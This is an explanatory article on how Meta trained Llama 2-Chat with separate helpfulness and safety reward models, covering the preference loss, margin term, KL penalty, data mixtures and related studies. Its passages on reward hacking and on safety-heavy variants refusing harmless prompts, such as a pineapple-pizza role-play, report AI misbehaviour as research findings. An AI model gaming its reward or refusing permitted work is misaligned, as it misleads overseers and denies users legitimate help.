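# Llama 2-Chat's separate helpfulness and safety reward models and how they were used in training

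## What was Meta building, and what does a reward model do?

Llama 2-Chat is a family of chat models that Meta released in July 2023 for research and commercial use. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and a chat model is a language model further trained to answer a user's requests. The released models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The accompanying paper, *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), also reports results for a version with 34 billion parameters. Meta held that version back because it lacked time to red-team it, which involves having people try to provoke harmful answers.

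The Llama 2 paper is still of interest mainly because it disclosed so much. The makers of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude had put heavy effort into fitting their models to human preferences, but Touvron and colleagues complained that this work was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce. Meta described its own version in detail. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that a model of human preferences, called the reward model, scores highly. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

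### The pipeline

Training began with pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the next token across 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. A pretrained model can produce correct facts but can also drift off topic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a later Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B. Before any further training, it continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and a note on which day 2009 began. A model with the further training answered in two sentences.

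Supervised fine-tuning came next. Annotators wrote prompts and good answers to them, and the model learned to reproduce the answers. Meta started with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and too poor in quality, so it set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of a much smaller set commissioned from vendors. It stopped at 27,540 examples, partly because in a manual check of 180, the model's own answers were often competitive with the human-written ones. Meta then moved its annotation effort to comparing answers. The check was small and informal, but the decision makes sense, because annotators who can no longer write clearly better answers than the model may still be able to say which of two answers is better.

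The process then ran in a loop. An annotator wrote a prompt, had to choose one of two answers, and graded how much better it was on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The answers came from two different variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures (temperature sets how random the sampling is). Meta trained its reward models on these preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and the annotator's choice. It then used the reward models to train the policy, which is the language model being trained to produce answers. The improved policy supplied answers for later comparisons. New annotations arrived in weekly batches, and the loop produced five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

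Meta updated the policy using rejection sampling fine-tuning and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Rejection sampling fine-tuning involves sampling several answers to each prompt, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning the model on it. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, scores newly sampled answers and shifts the policy towards the better ones in small, clipped steps.

Both methods need scores faster than any group of people could supply them. Touvron and colleagues ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations with a batch size of 512, so each run needed roughly 100,000 to 200,000 scored answers. For the 70B model, each iteration took about five and a half minutes. Meta therefore trained a reward model on the annotators' judgements first, then trained the policy against that model.

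### From a pair of answers to a training signal

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that scores the answer. It is a language model with its last layer, which would normally predict the next token, replaced by a layer with one output. Annotators only choose the better of two answers, so training has to derive scores from these comparisons without any correct scores to learn from.

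The bridge is a statistical model of choice from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each of two competing items a positive strength, p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers the first to its share of the total, p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, shows how the reward model's loss follows. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential leaves

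$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1: zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers approach 1 and large negative ones approach 0. Training should make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of that probability:

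$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the answer the annotator chose, and y_r is the one the annotator rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loss for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, and Meta started from the same loss.

In an invented example, the prompt is "Why does bread rise?" Answer A explains that yeast gives off carbon dioxide and the dough traps it. Answer B attributes the rise entirely to the oven's heat. The annotator picks A. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, it ranks them correctly, with a gap of 1. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.731, so the model in effect gives the annotator's choice a 73% chance, and the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1, the sigmoid 0.269 and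 the loss 1.313.

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is minus the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, so it is −0.27 in the first case and −0.73 in the second. Gradient descent therefore raises A's score and lowers B's in both cases, but the correction is nearly three times as large when the ranking was wrong. At a gap of 4 the slope is only −0.018, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong or scores closely. The formula doesn't account for how strongly the annotator preferred A, and Meta tried to restore that information with a margin term.

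The loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average before reinforcement learning began. The added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. The loss never directly compares an answer about bread with an answer about explosives. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether a score means anything outside its own pair. This matters for Llama 2-Chat because Meta's rule for choosing between its two reward models compares a single safety score with a fixed cutoff of 0.15.

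That cutoff is on the 0-to-1 scale, which Meta got by applying the sigmoid to each raw score. The logit function, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), reverses the sigmoid. It turns 0.731 back into 1, and 0.15 into about −1.73. It also stretches out differences near the ends of the 0-to-1 scale. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.01 on that scale but about 0.7 on the raw one, as much as going from 0.5 to 0.67.

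The human judgements used to train reward models are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. In a cross-validation experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. A reward model with 70% accuracy may therefore be close to the highest accuracy its labels allow, and a policy trained against it will still receive incorrect feedback quite often.

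### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A policy that searches for high scores will also find the answers that the reward model overrates. Raising the score without making the answer better in human eyes is called reward hacking. The standard precaution is the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from where it started:

$$R = R_{\text{model}} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

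The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, compares the probabilities that the current policy π and the starting policy π₀ give to the same answers. If the current policy gives an answer a probability of 2% and the starting policy gives it 1%, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.69. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the current policy produces, and β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

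Every recipe includes this penalty, but it is less clear how much it contributes in practice. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's account of its early assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the coefficient at 0.001. Divergences were typically below 100, so the deduction was typically under 0.1. A response that scores 0.1 higher than another has a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison, instead of 50%. They thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary. Touvron and colleagues used larger coefficients on rescaled rewards, and reported that the penalty helped stabilize training and reduce reward hacking.

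### Three precedents from 2022

Very little of this was new in July 2023. InstructGPT already had the full sequence of demonstrations, comparisons, reward model and PPO. It used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of up to 175 billion parameters; larger reward models had proved unstable in training. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the training labels prioritized helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, so the reward model's training involved no serious trade-off between helpfulness and safety. They also noted that one could repeat the comparison and training steps indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from the supervised models.

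Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, found that the two goals were in tension, and trained one preference model (their name for a reward model) on the mixture. Its scores were less reliable at the high end, where the training data had few examples, and training pushes a policy toward that range. To address this, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the latest policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new policy. They repeated this process roughly weekly for about five weeks.

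Anthropic tested whether the newer data were better or just more plentiful. It trained one policy against a preference model built on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage of the project, and another against a preference model built on the same number drawn evenly from early, middle and late data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for refreshing the data, but both runs concerned only helpfulness, and the weekly collection added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming data. The results are therefore little evidence of how weekly updates would affect a safety score like Meta's.

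The closest precedent for Meta's two reward models came from DeepMind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) presented Sparrow, a dialogue agent with 23 written rules, including bans on threats and financial advice. DeepMind trained two reward models separately. The first learned from comparisons, much as in InstructGPT. The second estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a dialogue. It learned from people who had tried to make Sparrow break that rule and then judged whether it had. For reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the second model's scores over the rules, rescaled each model's output by its running mean and standard deviation, and added the two, along with small programmed rewards for valid and concise replies.

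Glaese and colleagues also trained on preferences alone, without the rule model. This made the answers much more popular with raters but increased the rate of rule-breaking. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and combining them with adversarial prompts in the training mix produced the lowest rate. Raters still clearly preferred the answers from that combination to those of the untrained baseline. These results support giving safety its own signal, but they don't show whether that signal has to come from a separate network, because no variant in the comparison used a single reward model trained on both kinds of judgement.

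Sparrow's second model classified rule violations, while Meta's safety reward model learned from pairs, as its helpfulness model did. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety were still in use two years later, when *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) described a set built on Llama 3 checkpoints. By then RLHF was a smaller share of post-training. Lambert recalls that it made up all of post-training soon after ChatGPT appeared, and he lists preference tuning in 2025 as one of three stages, between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

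Meta started from a working method and made several changes. It split the reward model into two, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It included the strength of each preference in the loss, whereas Bai and colleagues had recorded strengths but dropped the weakest comparisons and weighted the rest equally. It collected both safety and helpfulness comparisons as the policy improved. It used a rule to choose between the two scores instead of adding them, as DeepMind had. It also relied on rejection sampling for most of the rounds before introducing PPO.

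## Why train two reward models instead of one?

The Llama 2 paper briefly explains Meta's choice of two reward models, citing a finding by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb would help the person who asked for them but would break Meta's safety guidelines. Touvron and colleagues suggested that this tension may confuse a reward model during training. Two separate models would each have an easier task than a single model, which would have to pick the better of two answers and also tell adversarial prompts, written to draw out unsafe answers, from ordinary ones.

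### What a single model would have to learn

An invented toy model makes this concrete. Let d(y) be 1 if an answer goes into detail and 0 if it refuses. Let a(x) be 1 if the prompt is adversarial and 0 if it is ordinary. The simplest score adds the two features, with weights w and v:

$$r(x,y) = w\,d(y) + v\,a(x)$$

The term v·a(x) is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the training loss. The gap between a detailed answer and a refusal is then w, whatever the prompt. If w is positive, the model ranks the detailed answer first for bread and for explosives alike. If w is negative, it ranks the refusal first for both. Getting both right takes a product of the two features:

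$$r(x,y) = w\,d(y)\,\big(1 - 2a(x)\big)$$

With a positive w, the gap is now +w on ordinary prompts and −w on adversarial ones, so a single model has to detect adversarial prompts and penalise detail there instead of rewarding it. With two models, the helpfulness model could use w·d(y) for every prompt and the safety model could use −w·d(y).

Real reward models are large neural networks, which can represent a product like this. Meta's claim is therefore about how well a network learns the distinction from a limited number of noisy comparisons, which has to be settled by experiment. Using two models also still requires a way to recognize which score applies to a given prompt. Meta used a rule that relied partly on tags marking the prompts likely to draw unsafe answers, so the dataset supplied some of the information that a single reward model would have had to learn.

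The problem is harder when labels conflict. Suppose two annotators compare the same two answers to a prompt, one for helpfulness and the other for safety, and choose opposite answers. A model whose only input is the prompt and the answers can't match both labels. With equal numbers of opposite labels, the loss is lowest when the two answers get equal scores, so the model learns neither preference.

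Meta didn't report how often the two goals conflicted, but its data collection must have made such conflicts rarer. Safety annotators wrote adversarial prompts, so the safety and helpfulness datasets mostly covered different requests. Meta also excluded from the safety data any pair in which the chosen answer was unsafe and the rejected one safe, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. This settled the most direct conflicts in favour of safety before training began, which would also have helped a single model trained on the same data.

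### How far the two scores conflict

Touvron and colleagues printed two answers on which their reward models disagreed. In the first example, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set one up. The answer defines the scheme and lists the steps: find investors, promise high returns, create fake financial statements, and pay earlier investors with later investors' money. It ends by warning that Ponzi schemes are illegal. It scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. In the second example, a user asks how to rip off customers by selling them cars that don't run. The answer refuses, recommends honesty, and suggests seeking financial help if the business is struggling. It scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

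Meta picked these examples to illustrate the tension, so they don't show how common it is. The first example is also debatable, since much of the answer could come from an encyclopedia, but Meta treated it as unsafe and said it trained its models not to produce similar responses.

Meta also used a pair of scatter plots to compare the safety and helpfulness scores of responses from its safety test set, which annotators had labelled safe or unsafe. Some safe responses scored high on safety and low on helpfulness, like the refusal to the car dealer, and some unsafe ones scored low on safety and high on helpfulness. Meta didn't report how many responses fell into either group or how the two scores correlated. Two noisy models trained to judge the same quality would also disagree on some answers, so we can't tell from the plots how much of the disagreement comes from a real difference between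 helpfulness and safety.

Meta's tests of other developers' reward models give better evidence that helpfulness and safety can conflict. SteamSHP-XL, a public model trained to predict which answers people find more helpful, agreed with the annotators on only 34.2% of pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 43.8% of Meta's own safety pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so on these prompts the answer the model rated more helpful was usually the one annotators had rejected.

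Helpfulness and safety needn't conflict on ordinary prompts. In one of Meta's test prompts, the user asks the model to play a woman who calls pineapple on pizza an abomination, then invites her out for a slice. A version of the model trained on a quarter of the safety data cheerfully accepted, and its answer scored 0.74 for safety and 0.91 for helpfulness. The version trained on all the safety data declined and objected to the word "abomination", and its answer scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. The replies received similar safety scores but very different helpfulness scores, which is a decent argument for scoring helpfulness, whether or not a separate network does it.

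Those versions came from an experiment in which Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six variants with between 0% and 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. The mean safety score rose considerably, while the mean helpfulness score stayed constant. Meta guessed that it already had enough helpfulness data. But the helpfulness score was an average over a test set in which safety rarely came up. Variants trained on more safety data more often refused harmless prompts that look dangerous. Helpfulness and safety seem to conflict mainly on a fairly narrow range of requests, so an average over ordinary prompts will mostly fail to show the conflict.

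### What the accuracies show

If separate training made each task easier, each model should do best on its own kind of data. Touvron and colleagues tested both models on held-out preference pairs, counting how often each gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had chosen.

| Test set | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model | Advantage of the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Safety | 64.5% | 62.8% | +1.7 points |
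| Anthropic Harmless | 74.7% | 71.0% | +3.7 points |
| Meta Helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% | −7.0 points |
| Anthropic Helpful | 55.4% | 72.0% | −16.6 points |

Each model was more accurate than the other on its own kind of test set, but the gap was larger on helpfulness. The safety model was close to chance on both helpfulness sets, while the helpfulness model came within a few points of the safety model on both safety sets. Across these four sets and two more, of summaries and forum answers, the helpfulness model averaged 70.6% and the safety model 64.3%.

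The helpfulness model was something like a joint model. About half of its training mixture came from outside Meta's helpfulness data, and part of that half was Meta's safety data. The safety model's mixture, by contrast, contained only 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness model's broader mixture helps explain why it scored 71.0% on the harmlessness set, where SteamSHP-XL scored 34.2%. That comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and many other ways. Still, a single network can evidently learn to rank both helpfulness and safety pairs well above chance.

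The separate 70-billion-parameter safety model was only 1.7 points more accurate than the helpfulness model on Meta's safety set overall, but 4.4 points more accurate on pairs where annotators had called the chosen answer "significantly better". On those pairs, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the safety model made a little over half as many errors. Meta considered accuracy on such distinct pairs the most important for improving the policy. On the equivalent pairs in the helpfulness set, the helpfulness model scored 80.7% and the safety model 64.6%.

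The make-up of the safety data also pulls the average down. The chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe in only 18% of pairs. Both answers were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. Meta reported that its safety model got 94.3% of the safe-against-unsafe pairs right, which are the ones that matter most for safety, but fewer than 60% of each other kind. If the two models did equally well on the other 82%, and the test set had the same make-up, the whole 1.7-point gap would come from the safe-against-unsafe pairs, and the helpfulness model would be about 9 points behind on them. This figure is a guess because Meta published no matching breakdown for the helpfulness model.

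Part of the safety model's lead over the helpfulness model came from an extra loss term rather than from training the two separately. Meta added this term to the safety model to use the safe and unsafe labels directly. Without it, the safety model's accuracy on the safety set was 63.7%, only 0.9 points higher than the helpfulness model's. A developer could in principle add the same term to a single model.

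To test whether two reward models were better than one, Meta would have had to train a single model of the same size on all the data, with the extra safety term, and test it on both sets. The Llama 2 paper reports no such model. Meta did try different data mixtures for each of its two models, but it published only the final ones. It wrote that the tension between helpfulness and safety was "potentially" the reason each model did best in its own domain, but the results in the table are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that each model had seen more data from its own domain.

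### The case for a single model

Bai and colleagues had already studied this problem with a single preference model. They found that a model trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did worse than chance on the other, which matches the result for SteamSHP-XL. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data largely fixed this, and the model could then favour a useful answer to an ordinary question and a polite refusal of a harmful one. Larger preference models handled the mixture better than small ones. This weakens Meta's argument for separate models, because Llama 2-Chat's reward models were large by the standards of 2023.

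It doesn't refute the argument, because Anthropic's policies still showed the tension during reinforcement learning, and early versions tended to give overcautious replies to anything sensitive. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still push the policy too far towards refusing, because training optimizes the policy for the highest score.

In the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, on a later Chinese model family, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) described Llama 2 as using separate reward models to deal with conflicting preferences. They objected that extra models make training slower and more expensive. The objection has some force when each reward model is as big as the policy, because reinforcement learning has to run every reward model on every sampled answer. They instead used a conditional reward model, a single network that reads a system prompt (an instruction placed before the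 conversation) describing the kind of preference to apply. Separate prompts covered harmlessness, helpful dialogue, and subjects such as code and mathematics.

An ordinary reward model computes a single score, r(x, y), so when the helpfulness and safety labels for a pair of responses disagree, it is trained to rank the pair both ways. A conditional model computes r(x, y, c), where c is the criterion. The two labels then belong to different inputs, and the network can fit both while sharing everything else it has learned about language and facts. Two separate models can also fit both labels, because each criterion has its own weights.

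The InternLM2 team tested conditional prompts by training reward models on mixed data with and without them. Accuracy was markedly lower without the prompts on several public datasets, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. This supports part of Meta's reasoning, since mixing criteria without specifying which one applies seemed to cause confusion. However, neither team compared a conditional reward model with a pair of separate ones, so their results don't show whether one conditional model can match two separate ones.

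The separate safety score had a practical use in context distillation, in which the model answers an adversarial prompt with a safety instruction in front of it and then trains on that answer with the instruction removed. This improved bad answers but sometimes made good ones vague, so Touvron and colleagues kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original. A single blended score would have been less suitable, because a drop in helpfulness could hide a gain in safety. A conditional model would serve just as well, because it can also produce a separate safety score.

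### The case for separate labels

There is better evidence for separating the labels than for separating the networks. Meta said that separating the labels allowed each kind of annotation to have its own guidelines. For instance, safety annotators were told to focus on adversarial prompts. Meta didn't report agreement figures for its preference labels, so the measurements have to come from other sources.

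Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University made the comparison in *SAFE RLHF* (2023), a few months after Llama 2's release. They used Alpaca-7B, a small model built on the first LLaMA. Their crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. An answer that complies in an organised way ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. An annotator who has to give a single ranking must decide how much each criterion counts, and two careful people may well decide differently.

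Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers relabel the responses from their first round of training with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If these are choices between two answers, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so agreement was 11.65 points above chance for the overall preference, 19 for helpfulness and 16.53 for safety. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels, and on average approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

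Less noisy labels should help any reward model, whether one or two are trained. But the result depends on the instructions. InstructGPT's labelers, who were told to put helpfulness first, agreed even more often than this on a single overall comparison, though with different prompts and more training. A clear rule for resolving conflicts may recover some of the agreement lost by asking for a vague overall verdict. Separate labels also take more work, because annotators have to judge every pair twice.

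Dai and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO on the combined labels. In GPT-4's evaluation, helpfulness improved notably over Alpaca-7B, but harmlessness improved much less than it did with the full method, which used separate labels, two reward models and a constraint on harmful output. Because all three changed at once, the difference can't be attributed to the labels alone.

The same group later repeated the comparison on a larger scale. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released 166,800 preference comparisons of both kinds. The single-preference data recorded one judgment that weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, while the dual-preference data recorded a separate judgment for each. The group fine-tuned three Alpaca models, built on successive generations of Llama, and measured how often each model beat the version before fine-tuning.

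| Model | Single preference: helpfulness | Single preference: harmlessness | Dual preference: helpfulness | Dual preference: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on dual preferences did better than those trained on single preferences in all six comparisons. Helpfulness rose by 3.1 to 5.9 points. Harmlessness rose by more than 5 points for two models but by only 0.4 for Alpaca1. It is encouraging that both measures improved, because a method that only shifted the balance towards safety would have reduced helpfulness. But, as in the earlier experiment, the training method changed along with the labels. The single-preference models used ordinary RLHF with one reward model, while the dual-preference models used the constrained method with two. A cleaner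 test would have been to train two reward models on the dual labels and add their scores, or to train one conditional model on those labels.

Ji and colleagues also ran the dual-preference method on BeaverTails, an older dataset from the same group with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. All six win rates were lower than those from the new single-preference data. For example, Alpaca2's harmlessness win rate was 63.8% with the older separate labels and 88.6% with the newer combined ones. The new dataset had clearer responses, and it combined human and AI judgements to make the labels more consistent. Better data made more difference than separating the two aims did, at least in these experiments.

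## How was each reward model trained, and how accurate was it?

For both reward models, annotators had to pick one of two answers, with no option for a tie, and grade the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better / unsure. Meta's dialogues averaged 3.9 turns and 234 tokens per answer, compared with 3.0 turns and 88 tokens in Anthropic's public helpfulness data.

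Touvron and colleagues had annotators compare two responses per prompt, mainly to collect as wide a range of prompts as possible. A ranking like InstructGPT's produces many pairs, but they all share one prompt.

A forced choice also produces some labels that are close to guesses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kept the forced choice for a later Nvidia dataset to discourage annotators from staying neutral. Three to five people judged most pairs. In 22% of cases the combined judgement was zero because the annotators disagreed about which answer was better. Nvidia dropped those pairs, whereas Meta kept its closest comparisons in the training data.

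Safety annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out an unsafe answer. Each prompt combined a risk category with an attack vector, such as a false premise, role play or deliberate misspelling. The risk categories were criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice. The annotators then chose the safer answer under Meta's guidelines. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger first, explained the risks, and then added further information if possible.

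Annotators also labeled each answer in the safety data as safe or unsafe. About 44% of the answers were unsafe, and in 82% of the pairs they ranked, both answers had the same label.

Meta left out pairs with an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one, which probably makes the safety model look a little more accurate than it was. The test pairs came from the same annotation batches, so if Meta filtered them the same way, they contained no cases in which an annotator's preference contradicted the safety labels.

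### Starting point and training data

Each reward model started as a checkpoint (a saved copy) of the chat model, so that it would share the chat model's knowledge. Touvron and colleagues worried that a mismatch in knowledge would lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, which are confident false statements. For example, if only the chat model had learned an obscure chemist's date of birth, the reward model couldn't distinguish the right date from an invented one, and might give the invented one a higher score because the sentence around it read better.

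The argument is sensible, and it counts against InstructGPT's use of a reward model far smaller than its largest policies. But Meta published no experiment that varied the starting checkpoint, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Meta trained the reward models for only one pass over the data because training longer had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. Each step used 512 preference pairs, or 1,024 answers. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70B model and 10⁻⁵ for the smaller ones, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

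Meta also trained the reward models on data from seven open-source datasets. These contained about 1.5 million comparisons, over a million of them from the StackExchange forums. Meta first used them to start training the models while it was still collecting its own annotations. It kept them because it saw no loss of accuracy and thought the variety might help the models generalize and make reward hacking harder.

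The two models used different mixtures:

- The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness data, plus an equal amount drawn from Meta's safety data and the open-source datasets.
- The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, which together made up 90% of its mixture. The other 10% came from Meta's helpfulness data and open-source helpfulness data.

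The 10% of helpfulness data in the safety model's training mix was especially useful on pairs in which both answers were safe, as would be expected if annotators often chose between two safe answers on ordinary quality. Meta doesn't fully describe the helpfulness model's mix. It sampled the second half "uniformly", which could mean that every comparison had an equal chance of being chosen or that every dataset did. In the first case, StackExchange would supply a large share.

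### The margin term

The standard loss treats a pair graded "significantly better" exactly like one graded "negligibly better". *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a later paper on reward models for role-playing dialogue, objects to the same uniform treatment. Meta's remedy was to subtract a margin, m, from the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

The stronger the preference, the larger the margin. Meta tried a small set of margins and a large one. Take the invented bread example again, in which the reward model scores the chosen answer at 1.5 and the rejected one at 0.5, a gap of 1. The loss and its slope now depend on the annotator's grade:

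| Grade | Small margin | Loss | Slope | Large margin | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.693 | −0.50 | 3 | 2.127 | −0.88 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.540 | −0.42 | 2 | 1.313 | −0.73 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.414 | −0.34 | 1 | 0.693 | −0.50 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.313 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.313 | −0.27 |

In the top row with the large margin, the model has already ranked the pair correctly, yet it gets the correction that the standard loss would apply if the ranking were wrong by 2. The margin moves the whole loss curve to the right. Training keeps widening the gap even once the gap equals the margin, because the slope there is still −0.5.

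As a side effect, the margin pushes scores further apart even when annotators are no more certain, which is easier to see with noisy labels. Suppose annotators compare many similar pairs, favour the same kind of answer three times out of four, and always grade their choice "better". The standard loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log 3, or 1.10, which the sigmoid converts back to 75%. The best gap rises to 1.52 with the small margin and 2.71 with the large one. If the two scores are equally far above and below zero, the sigmoid converts them to 0.63 and 0.37 under the standard loss, 0.68 and 0.32 with the small margin, and 0.79 and 0.21 with the large one.

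When Meta trained its reward models with the margin, their scores split into two clusters, and the larger margin made the split more pronounced. Touvron and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards, and recommended more work on calibration.

What the margin bought in return was a small gain in accuracy. Meta trained the helpfulness model with no margin, the small margins and the large ones, and measured how often each version ranked the annotator's choice first on the Meta Helpfulness test set:

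| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The largest improvement was 1.6 points, on the clearest pairs. The large margins did slightly worse than no margin on the closest pairs, so their average was just below the small margins' average.

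Meta gave no error bars and reported no repeat runs. It held out 1,000 pairs from each of its 14 batches, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs, and the standard error of a single accuracy would be at least 0.4 points. The differences between versions are more reliable than this suggests, because all three versions ranked the same pairs. The order was also the same on each of the three clearer grades, with large margins the most accurate, then small margins, then none. The effect is probably real but very small. Meta didn't publish a margin comparison for the safety model.

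### Later tests of the margin

The most direct later test comes from Wang and colleagues at Nvidia. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs, each with one of three strengths, and compared three losses. One was the standard loss. The second was Meta's, with margins of 1, 2 and 3, which match the non-zero values in Meta's large set. The third was a new "scaled" loss, which multiplies the standard loss by the strength instead of subtracting the strength from the gap:

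$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

They scored the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The overall score is the mean of the scores in four categories.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
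| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |

The margin made no difference overall, though the safety score rose by about four points and the reasoning score fell by about three. In a second set of runs, Wang and colleagues started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The scores were 92.7 with the standard loss, 93.0 with the margin and 93.7 with the scaled loss. The starting model alone had scored 93.0, so only the scaled loss improved on it.

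Once the model has learned a strong preference, a margin keeps pushing the scores apart more than scaling does. In the bread example with a strength of 3, the slopes are similar at a gap of 1, at −0.81 with scaling and −0.88 with the margin. At a gap of 4, they are −0.05 with scaling and −0.27 with the margin. Scaling gives strong preferences more weight in training without stretching the scores. In this example, it has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data. When annotators favour one kind of answer three times out of four, it leaves the best gap at 1.10.

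Nvidia's data were much smaller and cleaner than Meta's. It is hard to judge consistently how strong a preference is. Before filtering, Nvidia's annotators had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489 for direction and strength together, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Discarding outlying judgements and disputed pairs raised it to 0.878. Meta described no comparable filtering, and a margin based on noisier grades could help less or do more harm.

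Wang and colleagues also used the three losses in Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The resulting policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena Hard benchmark, with confidence intervals of nearly three points either way. The choice of loss made no visible difference to these scores, whatever its effect on ranking accuracy.

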